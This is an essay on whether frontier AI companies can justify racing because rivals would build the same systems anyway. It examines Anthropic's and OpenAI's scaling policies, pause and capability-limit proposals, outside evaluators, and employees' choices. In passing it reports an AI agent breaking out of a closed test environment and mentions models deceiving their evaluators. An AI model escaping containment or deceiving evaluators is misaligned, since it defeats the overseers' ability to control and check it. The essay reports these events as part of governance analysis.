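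A company can make the world more dangerous by adding to competition, even if its own products are the safest on sale. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose the chance of a catastrophe would have been 10% if a careful company had never existed. Other developers copy its safety methods, which cuts the chance to 8%. But competition from the company also brings dangerous systems forward by a year, and losing that year adds 3 percentage points, raising the chance to 11%. If the lost year adds only 1 point, the chance is 9% and the company has done some good.

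Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the defense. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. He also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. This is his testimony about his own company, but some events fit it. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November. But the White House had recommended such steps between the two announcements, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

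Even if Anthropic should never have entered the race, its rivals will still be there if it leaves now. Because it sped them up, it owes help in slowing them down where it can, and it should slow down itself when it has a large enough lead.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to make a stricter promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. The company dropped the promise in February 2026. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine it made little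 sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The July 2026 version of the replacement is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. It says that if one developer paused and others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise before the situation meant to justify this had arisen. Preparing early is sensible, but the old footnote already covered a rival that went ahead without proper safeguards, so it isn't obvious why Anthropic had to drop the promise.

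Anthropic's policy calls the replaceability defense "marginal risk analysis" and defines it as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The policy sets duties for Anthropic when it uses that argument, and makes three other promises that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it must know first |
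|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead | Clear evidence that no competitor is close |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does | Strong evidence about all of them |
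| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | Strong evidence that the safeguard works better |
| AI is imposing a high risk industry-wide, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk | To report how it compares with competitors, how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation | That the risk is high, in its own judgment |

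If marginal risk, the risk Anthropic's models add to the risk from everyone else's, plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and a separate trust that appoints some of its directors must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

These duties cover much of what someone who relies on the defense owes, and few arms companies publish anything like them. But Anthropic has to delay only if nobody is close behind it or if everybody close behind it is careful. If one careless rival is close, Anthropic has to explain itself and perhaps get approval, but it doesn't have to slow down. The lesser-evil defense is most tempting in that case, and Anthropic writes in its policy only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover.

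The burden of proof is also the wrong way round. Someone who defends dangerous work by pointing to a replacement should have to show that the replacement exists. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that none does, so when it is unsure, it may go ahead. The promise about careful competitors is demanding in a similar way. If Anthropic is 90% sure about each of four competitors, and the four are independent, it is only

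0.9⁴ = 66%

sure about all of them, which is hardly strong evidence.

These details began to matter on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the "highly capable" threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of such automation. Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and notes that a day earlier the company had said, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

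If a model that crosses the line is imminent, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on how close it thinks OpenAI, Google and the others are. Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry, which suggests he thinks they are close. He may be right, but that belief also lets the company carry on, so the public needs to see the evidence for it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

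This clause puts the burden of proof in the right place, because OpenAI had to confirm that the rival had acted and could not rely on a forecast. But the comparison with the rival sets a low standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a careless rival's stop 40%. OpenAI's could fall to 41% and still be more protective than the rival's, and only OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk would prevent this. Since OpenAI would already have built the better safeguards, keeping most of them might require little further sacrifice. It would then be like the rescuer in Horton's example, who has already accepted the sacrifice and has no excuse for saving only one child.

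### Limits for everyone

Companies that cite a race to justify their work should want a way to end it. Both companies say they do, and their statements became more specific during 2026.

Anthropic's June report *When AI builds itself* describes how AI might come to design its own successors without human help (recursive self-improvement). The company said the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's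 CEO, Dario Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead."

The next month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

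None of these people promised to stop if the others did, though campaigners have asked for that promise. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London to demand that the company commit to halting if its competitors agreed to halt. Anthropic's statement in June comes close to such a commitment, but it names no companies, sets no date and leaves "multiple" undefined. It describes a pause that Anthropic would support but doesn't bind the company to join one.

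Amodei wrote in a November essay that a pause is undesirable, which makes Anthropic's position harder to interpret. If the company shares that view, it doesn't prefer everyone stopping to everyone continuing, so its rivals' behaviour isn't what keeps it from stopping. Amodei does want everyone to slow down. Anthropic can therefore fairly say that competition prevents it from going more slowly, but it needs a different argument against stopping.

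Competition law is an obstacle to coordination between AI companies. Amodei points out that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, since companies that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. This gives companies a reason to ask for a law or for permission to talk, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the terms they would accept.

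OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal. In late November Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits on their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to build it, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same.

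Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to the word that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the right word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2.

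Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to collaborate, and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, so it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. A company at the limit could keep making its models more capable with more reinforcement learning, so the limit would push everyone to do more of it. He also thought companies could easily game the limit.

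Someone who relies on the defense may object to a particular agreement as long as he says which one he would accept. Anthropic has partly done this. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced systems.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen if one didn't. Without checks or penalties to make it binding, an agreement would probably last only if the companies are in an assurance game and trust each other.

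OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). In June, Anthropic thought its rivals needed six to twelve months to catch up, and 14 days is 4% to 8% of that. These small steps show that a company can hold back alone without losing its place, so each company should explain why it can't hold back further.

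OpenAI and Anthropic have mixed records on legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. Pachocki wrote in September that voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory standards, according to Mink in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. It preferred federal rules and warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a lighter California law, SB 53, which passed.

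A company can honestly prefer federal law to state law, but then it ought to push for federal law as hard as it resisted the state bill. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it does. American lobbying records show how much a company spends and which bills its lobbyists discuss, but not what they ask for. Anthropic promises to report its advocacy if it relies on marginal risk, and its published safety roadmap includes goals for its policy work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments but says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

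### Letting outsiders in

A company that says it is more careful than its rivals should let outsiders check that claim. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

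OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A right to request delays gives OpenAI less control than a veto would, but how much less depends on what happens to an assessor who refuses.

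Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank examiners matter because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it can't fine the company or stop it from training a model. Bad publicity may be a substantial penalty for a company about to sell shares, but it would work much less well against a company that investors already expected to be reckless.

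An evaluator inside one company also doesn't learn much about whether the others would take that company's place. METR is a partial exception because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could in principle tell whether each company's beliefs about the other are accurate, although its confidentiality duties will probably limit what it can publish. It has no such access to the Chinese developers Amodei has in mind when he warns about authoritarian powers.

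The loss figures may turn out to be more useful here. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". It gives the public a clearer picture too. If all the companies measured loss on the same text, outsiders could start to estimate how far ahead the leader was, even though the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead depends on the size of that lead, which at present only Anthropic decides.

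Anthropic will also show the full version of each risk report to at least 200 employees. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must read the report and publish comments. These are good rules for facts that would be dangerous to publish, but they would be better if the company always showed an outsider its comparison with competitors, where it has the most reason to flatter itself.

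Amodei's exit condition is the weakest of the disclosures. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what would convince him. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned a specific fact, that Germany had no large bomb project. Anthropic could say, for instance, that it would stop if its models deceived their evaluators in a specified way and it couldn't fix the problem within six months.

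### Should anyone take the job?

An engineer at an AI company can use the replaceability defense twice. She can say that another company would build the system if hers didn't, and that another engineer would do her job if she didn't. She hardly needs the second claim if the first succeeds and her company makes the world safer, but if the first fails, her defense depends entirely on the second.

Suppose her company does 1,000 units of harm a year on balance, and her work is responsible for 10 of them. If she refused the job, there is a 90% chance that the company would hire someone 80% as effective. By taking it she adds

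10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 units

That is much less than 10, but more than nothing. If she is exceptional and the next candidate would be only half as effective, she adds 5.5. 80,000 Hours guessed that highly specialised workers mostly add to their industry rather than displace other workers, and the best AI researchers are among the most specialised workers. So a leading researcher may be harder to replace than her company, which thinks its rivals are less than a year behind.

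Safety researchers don't need the defense if their work is good in itself, but being replaceable reduces the good they do. If the next applicant would test the models just as carefully, the person who takes the job adds little beyond lending the company her good reputation.

The later advice from 80,000 Hours against seriously harmful jobs counts against some jobs at AI companies more than others. Someone who makes models more powerful has to show that this work isn't seriously harmful, and promising to donate her salary doesn't show that. It is much easier to justify guarding the models against theft or testing them for signs of deception. But groups such as METR do some of the same testing without building the models, so a safety researcher should ask whether she could do as much good there.

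There is still a case against taking the safety job. Good safety work can make a dangerous product easier to sell, and respected safety researchers can reassure colleagues and the public, as decent officials did in Arendt's account. The case is strongest at a company that ignores its safety staff, because their presence reassures people without making the product safer. At a company that delays a release when safety staff object, they may prevent more harm than anyone outside could. A candidate can ask for examples of such delays before she accepts.

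Amodei's story about recruits is awkward for engineers who think their choices don't matter. If companies change their practices because a few candidates explain why they went elsewhere, a candidate who refuses Anthropic's offer can influence Anthropic in the same way. She has to give her reason, because an unexplained refusal looks the same as one over pay. Someone else may still take the job, but the company will know that she turned it down because of its conduct.

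Employees also have more power together than any of them has alone. A company could probably find a replacement within months for one of the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but replacing its chief scientist and several hundred colleagues would take much longer. The signatories asked the government to act but didn't say what they would do if it didn't. They could go further by committing, for example, to stop work on self-improving AI once a stated number of colleagues at each of the main companies had promised the same. That would also avoid the complaint that one company was disarming alone. It is unknown whether many would sign, and those with valuable shares would have the most to lose.

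A person who joins an AI company to make AI safer, and then waits for one more batch of stock, may end up staying for the money. She can guard against this by keeping enough savings to quit and by deciding before she starts what would make her leave.

Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, but staff at Anthropic have more freedom. The company says it accepts anonymous reports of breaches of its safety policy, protects the people who make them, and won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. They must still keep its technical secrets. An employee could base an exit condition on the policy's own terms. She might resolve to leave if the company justified a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals and she found from the full report that nobody had seriously tried to learn what those rivals were doing.
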